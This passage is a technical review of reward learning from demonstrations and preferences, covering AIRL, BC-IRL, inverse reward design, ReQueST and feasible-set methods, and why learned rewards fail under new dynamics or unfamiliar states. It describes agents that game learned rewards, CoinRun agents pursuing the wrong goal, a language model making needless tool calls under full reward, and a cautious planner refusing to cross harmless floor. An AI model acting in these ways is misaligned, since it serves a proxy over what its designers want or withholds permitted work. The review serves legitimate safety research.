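Breaking the correlation, rather than the new set of problems alone, caused the needless searches. A model trained on the same questions without cues searched on only 2% to 4% of the DeepMath problems that included a cue, so the cue's wording alone did not cause the effect.

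The grid provides less evidence about unfamiliar inputs. The model already solved about 90% of the GSM8K problems before this training, so they were not very unfamiliar to it. The interaction was also inconsistent, since two cues had a larger effect on the new problems and the third had a smaller one. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Rewards that only work in the training environment

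Even the demonstrator's complete policy, with no state left out, does not determine the reward. One reason is potential-based shaping, the change that EPIC ignores:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, so the best policy stays the best.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this harmless-looking ambiguity can ruin a learned reward when the dynamics change. The corridor shows how, if we add a discount factor of 0.9. Let Φ be the value of the best policy from each cell: 0.81 in the middle, 0.9 one cell to the right, 0.729 one cell to the left, and 0 once the run has ended. From the middle, the shaped rewards are

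0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 for stepping right, and
0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.15 for stepping left.

In every cell, pressing "right" earns 0 and pressing "left" earns a negative reward, so the shaped reward fits the demonstrations perfectly. If the controls are then reversed, so that pressing "right" moves the robot left, the robot must press "left" to reach the coin, but the learned reward still penalises that. The robot instead presses "right" three times and arrives at the empty end.

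The damage comes from storing the reward as a function of the state and the action. If the learner had stored it as a function of the state and the next state, the shaping terms would also have cancelled under the reversed controls. This is why EPIC can safely ignore shaping when it compares rewards across environments.

As an extreme case, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that under the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, log π(a|s), is itself a reward that explains the demonstrator's behavior perfectly, with no reward learning needed. The exponentials of these rewards add up to 1 across the actions in each state, so every state has a value of log 1 = 0. The agent then has no reason to prefer one next state to another, so it picks each action in proportion to its exponentiated reward, which reproduces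 π.

Learning this reward is equivalent to behaviour cloning, yet the paper proves that the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Recovering the exact reward matters when either changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward. The paper recovers it using outside knowledge, such as the reward for doing nothing in each state.

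Fu and colleagues instead restrict what the reward can depend on. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a discriminator to distinguish the demonstrator from the learner, as GAIL does, but gives it a particular structure. It computes

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator as e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), where π is the learner's current policy. After training, the engineers keep g as the reward and discard h. Because g cannot depend on the action, h has to absorb the shaping.

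According to the theory, g will equal the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the environment is "decomposable". Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, and an environment is decomposable if chains of these links connect all its states.

The corridor is not decomposable. Two cells are linked if the robot can reach both in one step from the same cell. If the cells are numbered from 1 to 7, the robot can move only to a neighbouring number, so odd cells link only to odd cells and even cells only to even ones. Without discounting, a learner could raise the reward of every even cell and lower that of every odd cell by the same amount. This reward would fit the demonstrations just as well, because the robot always alternates between odd and even cells. But in a new environment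 where the robot can stand still, it might stop in an even cell to collect the bonus forever. Letting the robot stand still during training would link all the cells and expose the error.

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, AIRL with a state-only reward transferred much better than the alternatives. In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, it recovered the true reward and gave optimal behaviour under new dynamics, while a version that let the reward depend on actions did only marginally better than acting at random. Fu and colleagues then tested a maze in which they moved the opening in a wall from one side to the other. AIRL with a state-only reward was the only method that reached the goal consistently, because the action-dependent rewards favoured the old path, which was now blocked.

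In the disabled-ant test, the agent trained on the learned reward turned and crawled on its hind legs, and scored 130. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −59. An agent trained on the true reward scored 316, so the learned reward still led to less than half of the achievable score.

Restricting the learned reward to depend only on state also lowers performance when the true reward depends on actions. In ordinary imitation on HalfCheetah, where the true reward penalizes effort, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

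Later researchers often found that AIRL transferred poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists poor transfer, weak imitation and an unsatisfactory proof as three common criticisms. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) report that some critics blame the decomposability condition for being too idealised. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a condition on the matrix P, which contains the probabilities of moving between states under the best policy. They argue that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if P − I, where I is the identity matrix, has rank one less than the number of states.

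They then show that large random transition matrices almost always meet this condition, and conclude that the transfer failures come from the reinforcement learning algorithm. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy, then training on that reward in the new environment with an algorithm that reuses old data. They report significantly better transfer with this combination.

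The theoretical half of the argument is less convincing. In the random matrices, an agent can jump from any state to almost any other, whereas a robot moves to nearby states. The analysis does extend to environments with some known obstacles. The rank condition also seems too weak. It holds in a corridor where the robot returns to the middle cell after reaching an end, since every cell then leads into a single loop. But the robot still alternates between odd and even cells, so the alternating bonus fits the demonstrations and fails once the robot can stand still.

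Shaping therefore only partly fits the two-cause account. In the training corridor, pressing "right" always coincided with approaching the coin, which we could call a spurious correlation between an action and its result. But the alternating bonus is unrelated to success, and the robot meets no new kind of cell when it fails. More demonstrations in the same environment cannot remove either error, though demonstrations under different dynamics may.

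### A wrong model of the demonstrator

So far, the demonstrator has behaved as the learner assumed. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe what can go wrong when the demonstrator doesn't. For example, if someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a learner that assumes they knew will infer that they prefer walking to coffee.

In their worked example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. She can work on it on any day, at a cost of 1, and earns a reward R for finishing. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting makes it slightly less valuable. Alice puts it off until the last day.

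Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on Alice's choices with two models. One assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. After she had waited for six days, this model gave a very high probability that R was below the cost of the work, meaning that she didn't care about the task. The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards, and never gave that conclusion a high probability. When Alice finally did the work, the first model treated her whole record as noise, and its estimate of R returned almost to its starting value.

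The first model's error came from a wrong assumption about how Alice's goals produce her behaviour. No state was unfamiliar, and up to the last day each further observation increased the error. A longer delay before the deadline would have widened the gap between the models.

Predictive accuracy may not reveal such a mistake. In another of their examples, a person spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner with a better model of the person's plans could score lower if it got a few details wrong.

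*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) treats misspecification as a separate problem from ambiguity. Every IRL method assumes a behavioural model, which describes how rewards lead to behaviour, and no simple model will describe people exactly. So it matters whether a nearly correct model still gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate derived conditions for this for the three standard models (optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy).

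The Boltzmann model tolerates a fair amount of error. If the demonstrator tries every action sometimes and chooses the best actions most often, the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. This guarantee applies in the environment of the demonstrations, so the reward may not transfer to other environments. If the learned reward must also rank all policies correctly, including bad ones, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong estimate of how noisy the demonstrator is. The model of a perfectly optimal demonstrator tolerates no error.

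None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a small coin worth 1 lies one step away and a large coin worth 1.2 lies three steps away. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 values the large coin at 1.2 × 0.9² ≈ 0.97 and takes the small one. A learner that assumes no discounting will infer that the small coin is worth at least as much as the large one. If both coins are later placed one step away, an agent trained on that reward may take the small one.

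Skalse and Abate also prove that, for some true rewards, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the learned reward at least halfway along a scale from equivalent to completely opposed. The same is true of arbitrarily small errors about the environment's dynamics. Shaping helps to explain the discounting result. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the demonstrator's is 0.99 treats the wrong shaping terms as harmless. This leaves an error of 0.01 × Φ(s′), which can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be.

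A small, general inaccuracy in the model can be equally misleading. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who values the right-hand end of the corridor at 0.001 and the left-hand end at 0 would walk right 50.025% of the time. If the right-hand value were −0.001, the demonstrator would walk right 49.975% of the time. A change of 0.05 percentage points in behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

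These worst cases can overstate the practical danger. A demonstrator who barely prefers one end to the other loses almost nothing if the robot picks the wrong one. The theorems show that a nearly correct model of the demonstrator does not guarantee a good result, but they do not show how large the loss would be with typical human data.

A wrong model of people cannot explain the main experimental failures. Programs supplied the labels in the studies by Tien and colleagues and by McKinney and colleagues, and in most of the runs by Ibarz and colleagues, so those rewards failed without any human irrationality. With real people, a wrong model would add to those failures, and it could cause a loss even in the top left-hand cell of the two-by-two test, where neither main cause predicts one.

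### A correct reward and a wrong policy

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal after training on the right reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun's true reward, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

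The correct reward function could not prevent this, because an agent learns only from the rewards it receives in the levels it plays. In those levels, a function that rewarded reaching the end would have given the same rewards. This is the same ambiguity as in the moved-coin test, but here the error is in the policy rather than the reward.

Different parts of a trained agent can apparently resolve the ambiguity differently. The training algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the wall at the end permeable, the critic's value was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. The policy had learned to move right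 rather than to reach the wall that the critic valued, so repairing the critic would not necessarily have repaired the behaviour.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, but a few exceptions are not always enough. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, the experimenters placed the cheese randomly within a region around the upper right-hand corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

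In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The training levels contain no information about whether colour or shape defined the goal, so calling this a failure requires knowing what the designer wanted.

A policy may also fail in a new setting because it has lost competence, not because it has a different goal. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues calculate whether the agent's path is more likely under a model of an agent pursuing some goal or a model of one following a fixed policy. In a grid, their test gave a probability of being goal-directed above 99.9% for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and 7% for an agent that acted at random after starting in a new place. Some of the policies in Toyer and colleagues' benchmark froze when an object changed colour, which looks more like a loss of competence.

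When engineers train an agent in the old levels and move it to new ones, a failure could come from the reward, the policy or both. Retraining the agent in the new levels removes most of this uncertainty, because the baseline agent, trained there on the true reward, earns points for collecting the coin on the left.

The reward in the tool-use study was less clearly correct. Yang and colleagues rewarded the model only for a correct final answer, so it could search the web needlessly, ignore the result and still receive full reward. When they subtracted 0.5 for each call that another language model judged unnecessary, searches on maths problems fell to almost zero, with or without the cue. The original reward was therefore partly at fault, because it left out something the designers cared about.

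Their results also suggest that a correlation in the data is not enough to produce a shortcut. When they attached code-related cues just as consistently to the maths problems instead, the model was much less prone to run code needlessly on factual questions. It had improved on the factual questions during training, from about 45% to 75% correct, but had made little progress on maths. Yang and colleagues infer that a cue can trigger a tool's use only after the model has learned to use that tool well.

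The cue's meaning also mattered. Code-related cues attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. In the corridor, feature sizes determined which of two correlated features received the credit. A language model's existing associations with the cue seem to have a similar effect.

The strength of the correlation also mattered. For the answer-tag cue, the increase in needless searches on DeepMath fell from 21.7 percentage points to 11.7 when 20% of the cued examples were maths problems, and disappeared at 30%. Both proportions are far higher than the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun. The apparent threshold between 20% and 30% is tentative because there was only one run at each level.

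### Which failures the two causes cover

Unfamiliar states and spurious correlations explain the failures that occur when the data do not determine the reward of some feature or combination of features. The overvalued outer room in McKinney and colleagues' grid is a case of unfamiliar states, and the robot that pushes the spoon past the mouth has elements of both causes. Reward shaping is also possible because the data do not determine the reward, but it can cause a failure when only the dynamics change, without a new feature or a false cue to success. The data's failure to determine the reward therefore describes all these cases more completely than the two causes do, although it gives an engineer less idea of what to fix.

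Neither cause explains Alice's procrastination. The learner had relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and more of the same evidence would not have helped. CoinRun did involve a spurious correlation, but it affected the policy, and the reward was correct. Neither cause applies to Tien and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs, where the learned reward was roughly right but the training algorithm failed to optimise it.

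## What helps when the agent meets unfamiliar states?

If the demonstrations contain no hazard, even a better algorithm can't learn the hazard's reward from them. It can, however, choose a more sensible default for states the demonstrations don't cover, detect when it is relying on a default and act cautiously, or ask a person.

### Rewards that a new agent can learn from

In *BC-IRL*, Szot and colleagues find that maximum-entropy IRL assigns uniformly low rewards to states away from the demonstrated paths. Their method, named after behaviour cloning (BC), tries to avoid this by adjusting the reward so that a policy trained on it acts more like the demonstrator.

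Each round has two updates. In the inner update, the agent explores with its current policy, uses the current reward to score the states it reaches, and changes the policy slightly to raise that score. The outer update measures the squared difference between the new policy's actions and the demonstrator's. It then computes how a slightly different reward would have changed the inner update, and adjusts the reward to shrink the difference.

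For example, suppose an agent chooses a step length θ, the demonstrator's steps have length 1, and the learned reward is ψ times the step length. With a learning rate of 0.1, the inner update gives

θ′ = θ + 0.1ψ.

The outer loss is (θ′ − 1)², and its gradient with respect to ψ is 2(θ′ − 1) × 0.1. If θ and ψ both start at 0, the gradient is −0.2, so the outer update raises ψ, which makes the next inner update take a larger step. Once θ′ reaches 1, the gradient is 0 and the reward stops changing.

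The inner update uses every state the agent explores, including many that no demonstrator visited. The rewards for those unvisited states affect how the policy changes, so those rewards receive a training signal too.

Szot and colleagues first tested this on a point that moves around a plane towards a goal at the centre. They supplied four demonstrations, one from each corner, then froze each learned reward and trained new policies on it, from the same starting areas and from new ones that did not overlap them. The table gives the average squared distance from the goal at the end of a run:

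| Method | Same starts | New starts |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, computed exactly | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Ni and colleagues had used f-IRL to match the expert after relearning. Here it passed the relearning test again but failed from new starting points. Each method had only three training runs, and AIRL's runs varied widely.

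AIRL's failure was also less serious than it looks. When Szot and colleagues trained the new policy for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, it ended at a distance of 0.08 from the goal. The AIRL reward peaked near the goal, but it guided the agent so weakly that finding the peak took much longer. A perfect optimiser would have had low regret with either reward.

A harder version put an obstacle in the agent's way and started it in only one corner. From new starting points, BC-IRL's average distance was 0.79, about the same as exact maximum-entropy IRL's 0.83. Even from the original starting area, a new policy trained on BC-IRL's reward ended at 0.62, although the policy trained alongside that reward had reached 0.08. McKinney and colleagues found the same relearning failure in rewards learned from preferences.

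The main robotic test used a simulated Fetch arm with seven joints, which had to bring its tip within 10 cm of a target. In the 100 demonstrations, the targets lay in a cube with 20 cm sides. The test targets came from larger cubes, the largest of which has less than 5% of its volume inside the original. The table gives success rates for new policies trained on each reward and for old policies used unchanged:

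| Side of test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | BC-IRL policy | AIRL policy | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 35% |

In the 40 cm cube, the rewards clearly transferred better than the policies, as Russell's argument for IRL predicts. In the largest cube, AIRL's reward no longer had that advantage, and only BC-IRL's still did.

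Using 5 demonstrations instead of 100 barely changed the results in the largest cube (69% for BC-IRL and 42% for AIRL). We would expect this if the problem is where the demonstrations are rather than how many there are. In a second robotic task, where three fingers each had to reach a target, BC-IRL's final distance from the targets was about half of AIRL's.

The method requires an inner update that is differentiable with respect to the reward, which rules out popular algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) that learn from stored experience. It must also track gradients through the policy update, and Szot and colleagues used one inner update per round because that ran fastest. Training was sensitive to hyperparameters. When they raised the policy's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01, success in the training setting fell from 100% to 28%.

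BC-IRL would not solve the corridor's hazard test. No inner update involves a hazard, so the hazard's weight has a gradient of 0, as in maximum-entropy IRL. BC-IRL extends the training signal to everything the agent can explore in the training environment, but beyond that it depends on how the network extrapolates. The tests made extrapolation easier, because in a reaching task "closer is better" holds at any starting distance.

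### Acting on uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward that an engineer has written by hand. Most software would take that reward literally. They treat it as evidence about what the engineer wants, and only as good as the environments the engineer had in mind while writing it. Their model assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true return in training),

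where the return is that of the behaviour the written reward produces in the training environment, and β is how reliably the engineer picks a reward that works. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, a probability distribution over possible true rewards.

Suppose an engineer who has only seen the training corridor writes a reward of 1 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The robot walks right and earns a true return of w₁ + w₂. The hazard's weight, w₃, does not affect this return, so its posterior is the same as its prior, and the written 0 is not treated as evidence that hazards are harmless. The posterior also does not determine how the reward is split between the coin and the right-hand end, because rewarding the end would have worked just as well in training.

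The main experiment used a gridworld called Lavaland. The engineer's reward covered grass, dirt paths and a target, and the test maps added lava. An agent that took the written reward literally would cross the lava whenever it lay on the best route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent drew a set of rewards from the posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case return across them. It crossed lava far less often. The same approach also reduced a form of reward hacking in which features that were correlated in training were no longer correlated in the test.

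The worst-case rule matters as much as the posterior. Take the earlier choice between a 4-step route through a hazard and an 8-step route around it, with a reward of 1 for the coin and −0.1 per step. Suppose the agent knows only that the hazard's weight lies between −10 and 10, with every value equally likely. Three reasonable ways of using this information do not agree:

| Rule | Through the hazard | Around it | Choice |
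|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | 0.6 | 0.2 | Through |
| Highest worst-case return | −9.4 | 0.2 | Around |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 9.6 | 10.4 | Through |

A posterior over rewards does not protect an agent that maximises average return, because the agent behaves exactly as if the hazard's weight were 0. Minimising worst-case regret does not help either, because the agent's data don't rule out that the hazard is a treasure worth 10, and going around it would then be the bigger mistake.

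The worst-case return rule works with only a few samples. For example, if the weight is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, planning for the worst of ten draws instead of a single draw cuts the chance of crossing the hazard from 66% to 1.5%.

But the rule depends on each candidate reward's zero point, which the data cannot determine. Suppose one candidate reward gives 1 for road and 0 for grass, and another gives 0 for road and 2 for grass. The worst case is 0 for both surfaces, so they tie. If the trip has a fixed length, adding 3 to every value in the second reward doesn't change the ranking of routes under that reward, but it raises the worst case for road to 1, so the agent takes the road. Adding 3 to the first reward instead makes the agent take the grass. The designer therefore has to fix a zero point, for instance by measuring each reward relative to some familiar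 behaviour, and the choice affects what the agent does.

Bayesian methods were long impractical for games with images because each candidate reward normally requires solving a new planning problem. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoid this with Bayesian REX, a version of T-REX described in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They first train a network that summarises each game screen as a short list of features, then freeze it and treat the reward as a weighted sum of those features. They compute each demonstration's feature totals only once. Checking how well a set of weights explains the rankings then takes a few multiplications, and a laptop can draw 100,000 samples from the posterior in five minutes.

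Brown and colleagues use the sampled reward functions to put a cautious lower bound on a policy's performance. A policy that has a high average score but does badly under a substantial share of the samples may be exploiting an error in the learned reward. Engineers can use this to detect reward hacking without knowing the true reward.

The bound's reliability depends on the features. If the frozen network gives lava and dirt the same features, every sample gives them the same reward, and the posterior is no more uncertain about lava than about dirt. The posterior can even be more confident about unfamiliar inputs. For a state with features φ, the variance of the reward is φᵀΣφ, where Σ is the covariance of the weights. Kang and colleagues observed weaker signals for unfamiliar inputs. If this made every feature ten times smaller, the standard deviation of the reward would also be ten times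 smaller.

Ensembles, which measure uncertainty by how much the predictions of several networks differ, have a similar weakness. If the networks all default to the average of the same training data, their predictions for an unfamiliar state will match even though none of them was trained on it. They can also all favor the wrong feature, as nearly all the rewards did in the corridor calculation with small starting weights. Averaging helped in McKinney and colleagues' grid, but an engineer cannot assume that the networks' errors will differ.

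Even when the uncertainty estimate works, too much caution can stop the agent from acting. Suppose the coin is four steps away and the only route crosses a single tile of a new kind of floor. The floor is harmless, so fetching the coin is worth 0.6 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent's prior for the floor is the same normal distribution as before and it plans for the worst of ten samples, it will refuse to move about 96% of the time. Taking more samples makes the agent more cautious, because the lowest of ten averages about −1.5 and the lowest of a thousand about −3.2.

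Caution can also stop an agent from acting when it faces a spurious correlation. In the moved-coin test, one candidate reward might give −0.2 to the coin and 1.2 to the right-hand end, and another might give 1.3 to the coin and −0.3 to the end. The worst case is then negative for both the coin and the end, so a cautious robot will stand still if it can.

### Asking about what the data leave out

That agent could proceed after asking the person a single question about whether they prefer the route through the hazard or the route around it. The answer reveals whether the hazard's weight is below −0.4, which is enough to choose a route even though the exact weight remains unknown.

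It is better to ask a person about unfamiliar states before the agent has done anything dangerous. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST. It first uses recorded experience to learn a model of the environment that can generate new situations and predict the result of each action. The model is then used to construct imaginary trajectories, a person labels them, and an ensemble of reward networks is retrained on the labels. The agent acts in the real environment only after this process is finished.

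ReQueST constructs its imaginary trajectories with four different aims:

- to make the reward networks disagree as much as possible
- to get the highest predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the reward overvalues
- to get the lowest predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that it undervalues
- to be as unlike the earlier trajectories as possible

In the Atari experiments, joint training corrected overvalued behaviour only after the agents had found it by playing. ReQueST can correct it before the agent plays, because it searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. This search can also find errors that all the networks share, which a search for disagreement among them would miss.

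Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game. The learned rewards transferred to new starting positions significantly better than those from earlier methods, and the method also corrected reward hacking before deployment. Rahtz and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested it with human contractors on an object-collection task in a three-dimensional world. Their agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

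ReQueST's main weakness is its model of the environment. A model trained on recordings without lava has no basis for generating scenes with lava, so the person never gets to label them. ReQueST can combine familiar elements in new ways, such as a coin at the left-hand end, so it is better suited to new arrangements than to new kinds of object. It can also produce unrealistic scenes, and labeling scenes that could never happen may not improve the learned reward.

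Another approach is for the agent to wait until it meets new objects and ask about them then. The active version of inverse reward design that Mindermann, Shah and colleagues proposed in 2018 instead uses questions about a single training environment. The engineer chooses between candidate rewards, and the algorithm selects the questions expected to reveal most about the true reward. In the training corridor, the answers can't reveal anything about hazards, because the agent never meets one under any candidate reward.

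Liampas (2023) removes this restriction in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. The agent receives the environments it meets after deployment in batches. For each environment in a batch, it asks the person to compare candidate rewards and updates its posterior, which it then uses in the next batch. Meanwhile, it plans cautiously, much as in Lavaland. Liampas reports that the method needed fewer questions than earlier methods, learned the reward more accurately and adapted quickly to unknown features.

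Combining caution with questions makes sense because caution protects the agent until it has asked, and the answers let it stop being cautious. But the method works with a list of features and has to recognise when a new one has appeared. With camera images, recognising a new feature requires the same uncertainty estimate that can fail without warning. The method also needs a person who is available whenever something new appears and can judge what each candidate reward would lead to.

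Mahmud and colleagues, who described the car that might brake only for pedestrians with dogs, ask people to judge explanations of the reward, whereas the methods above ask about behaviour or candidate rewards. Their method learns a reward from ranked trajectories and builds verification tests from the same data. For each test, the agent explains which features account for its reward, and a person accepts or rejects the explanation. If the person rejects it, the agent offers alternatives, and the person's choice becomes further training data.

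In the dog-walking example, the car brakes correctly in every recording, so watching it would not reveal its mistake. An explanation that it stopped for "a pedestrian with dogs" does. The person can then choose "a pedestrian or a dog" instead, and a single answer like this rules out many wrong rewards.

This kind of verification depends on the explanation describing the reward accurately, which is easier to ensure for a short list of named features than for a large network. Because the tests come from recorded trajectories, they are more likely to reveal that a reward relies on the wrong familiar feature than that it omits a hazard nobody recorded. A person reading the explanation would have to notice that such hazards were missing.

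### Keeping every reward that fits

If nobody can answer the learner's questions, it can still keep every reward that fits the demonstrations (the feasible set) and choose a policy that takes all of them into account. The rules for choosing are much like those in the hazard table. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average regret over the set. Minimising the worst-case regret requires limits on the size of the rewards, because without them every policy's worst-case regret can be infinite.

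The average is easier to compute than it looks. A policy's return under the average of several rewards equals the average of its returns under each of them. The average regret of policy π is therefore

(average of the best achievable returns) − (return of π under the average reward).

The first term does not depend on π, so the policy with the lowest average regret is the best policy for the average reward function, or centroid.

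To average over infinitely many rewards, the learner must decide how to weight them. Lazzati and Metelli criticise a popular prior as biased because of how it does this. It gives equal weight to every reward with values between −1 and 1. In one of their examples, with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies, and each should be optimal for a quarter of the rewards. But as the discount factor approaches 1, one of them is optimal for only a sixth. Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the rewards by limiting how valuable a state can be and how much worse one action can be than the best, which gives equal weight to every policy the demonstrator might follow.

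With these weights, the centroid has a simple formula. For an optimal demonstrator, it can be scaled so that

- the demonstrator's action in a visited state earns 1
- any other action in a visited state earns 0
- every action in an unvisited state earns 1/A, where A is the number of actions.

Each action in an unvisited state is equally likely to be right, so all actions get the same reward. A hazard and ordinary floor therefore get the same value if the demonstrator never entered either.

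For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, the centroid is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's own policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* identified this reward as equivalent to behaviour cloning. There is a principled reason to choose the centroid, but it still mainly rewards a new agent for doing what the demonstrator did.

In the original environment, the best policy for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward if the learner has the right model of how the demonstrator behaves. In a new environment, the policy is guaranteed only to have the lowest average regret over the weighted set of rewards, and the true reward may be far from typical of that set. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the weights, which are neutral in the original environment, may favour some policies over others once the dynamics change.

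The corridor with reversed controls shows how the centroid can fail. This theory assumes that a run never stops, so the robot stays in an end cell once it arrives. The discount factor is 0.9. In the four cells from the middle to the right-hand end, pressing "right" earns a reward of 1 and pressing "left" earns 0. In the three cells on the left, which the demonstrator never visited, either button earns 0.5.

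With the controls reversed, the robot has to press "left" three times to reach the coin. It earns nothing on the way and 1 per step after that, a total of 7.29 after discounting. But it can instead press "right" in the middle cell, which earns 1 and moves it one cell to the left, then press "left" to come back for 0.5, and repeat this forever. This earns 7.63 after discounting, so the robot moves back and forth between the two cells and never collects the coin.

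In simulations on 10-by-10 grids, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the movement controls and sometimes blocked certain cells. Agents following the resulting policies tried to replay the demonstrator's actions in the states the demonstrator had visited. Copying actions is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but learning a reward was supposed to improve on it. The method also needs a table of all the states, so it does not yet apply to large or continuous environments.

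Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, shrink the feasible set by combining several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. Each demonstrator comes with a declared limit ε on how far their return falls short of the best possible. A reward stays in the set only if

(best achievable return) − (demonstrator's return) ≤ ε

holds for every demonstrator. The rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, so that ε has a fixed scale.

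Suppose a demonstrator chooses once between left and right, goes right with probability 0.9, and has a declared limit of 0.1 on expected loss relative to the best choice. If a reward favoured left by g, the demonstrator would lose 0.9g on average, so g can be at most about 0.11. The set of compatible rewards still contains some that prefer left, but only slightly.

A demonstrator who often goes wrong has a large ε and rules out very little, so adding bad demonstrators doesn't outweigh a good one, though it can in maximum-entropy IRL. Kim and colleagues construct a case where enough bad demonstrators make that method favor the wrong action by a wide margin, even though their own set stays close to the correct one. They construct a similar failure for ranking methods such as T-REX, but that example is less convincing because it doesn't compare the best demonstrator with the mediocre ones.

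New demonstrators help most when they visit state-action pairs that earlier ones didn't. Suppose the earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and a new one spends 30% of the time outside them. The set is then certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's ε is below 0.3/100, or 0.003. Kim and colleagues also prove that the set can come arbitrarily close to the correct one even if no demonstrator is near-optimal, as long as every badly wrong reward conflicts with at least one person's limit.

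However small the set becomes, it still contains a reward that gives everything the same value, because every demonstrator is optimal under that reward. The method therefore picks the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators' average return and the return of a baseline policy known to be poor, such as acting at random.

It can also add a penalty δ for state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited. Any policy must then fall short of the best return by at least

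δ × (share of time in unvisited pairs) − (smallest ε).

With δ = 0.5 and a smallest ε of 0.1, a policy that spends 40% of its time in unvisited pairs falls short by at least 0.1. This keeps the agent near the data, but it treats harmless and dangerous unvisited pairs alike, much as the worst-case planner did.

In the main experiment, 20 portals provided shortcuts across a 20-by-20 grid. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise walked. Kim and colleagues scored the truly best policy under the learned reward and measured how far its return fell below the highest possible. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap shrank from 0.389 to 0.043, but it barely changed for maximum-entropy IRL, from 0.564 to 0.550.

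Shortfall differs from regret, which scores the learned reward's best policy by the true reward. A constant reward would have a perfect shortfall of 0 while giving the agent no reason to go anywhere. The selection rule makes this unlikely, but the grid results don't measure how well a new agent would do.

In a second experiment, a small language model had to call arithmetic tools. Each of five demonstrators knew how to use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The experimenters measured how often the trained model scored a correct response above a nearly correct one. A constant reward gets only 50% on this measure. The method averaged 70%, and maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%.

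The main practical difficulty is setting the limits ε. Constraints can exclude the true reward if the limits are too small, and they exclude almost nothing if the limits are too large. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on validation data, but checks in the training environment cannot detect a reward that fails only in other environments. Their recovery theorems also assume one fixed environment. Adding demonstrators can determine the rewards of states that at least some of them could reach, but none of them will have encountered a hazard that appears only after deployment.

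## Does variation in environments and demonstrators remove spurious correlations?

The original demonstrations provide information only about the sum w₁ + w₂, but moving the coin once is enough to show that the demonstrator prefers it to the right-hand end. When the coin is in the left-hand end cell, walking left earns w₁ and walking right earns w₂, so walking left is better by w₁ − w₂. A demonstrator who walks left therefore shows that w₁ is larger than w₂.

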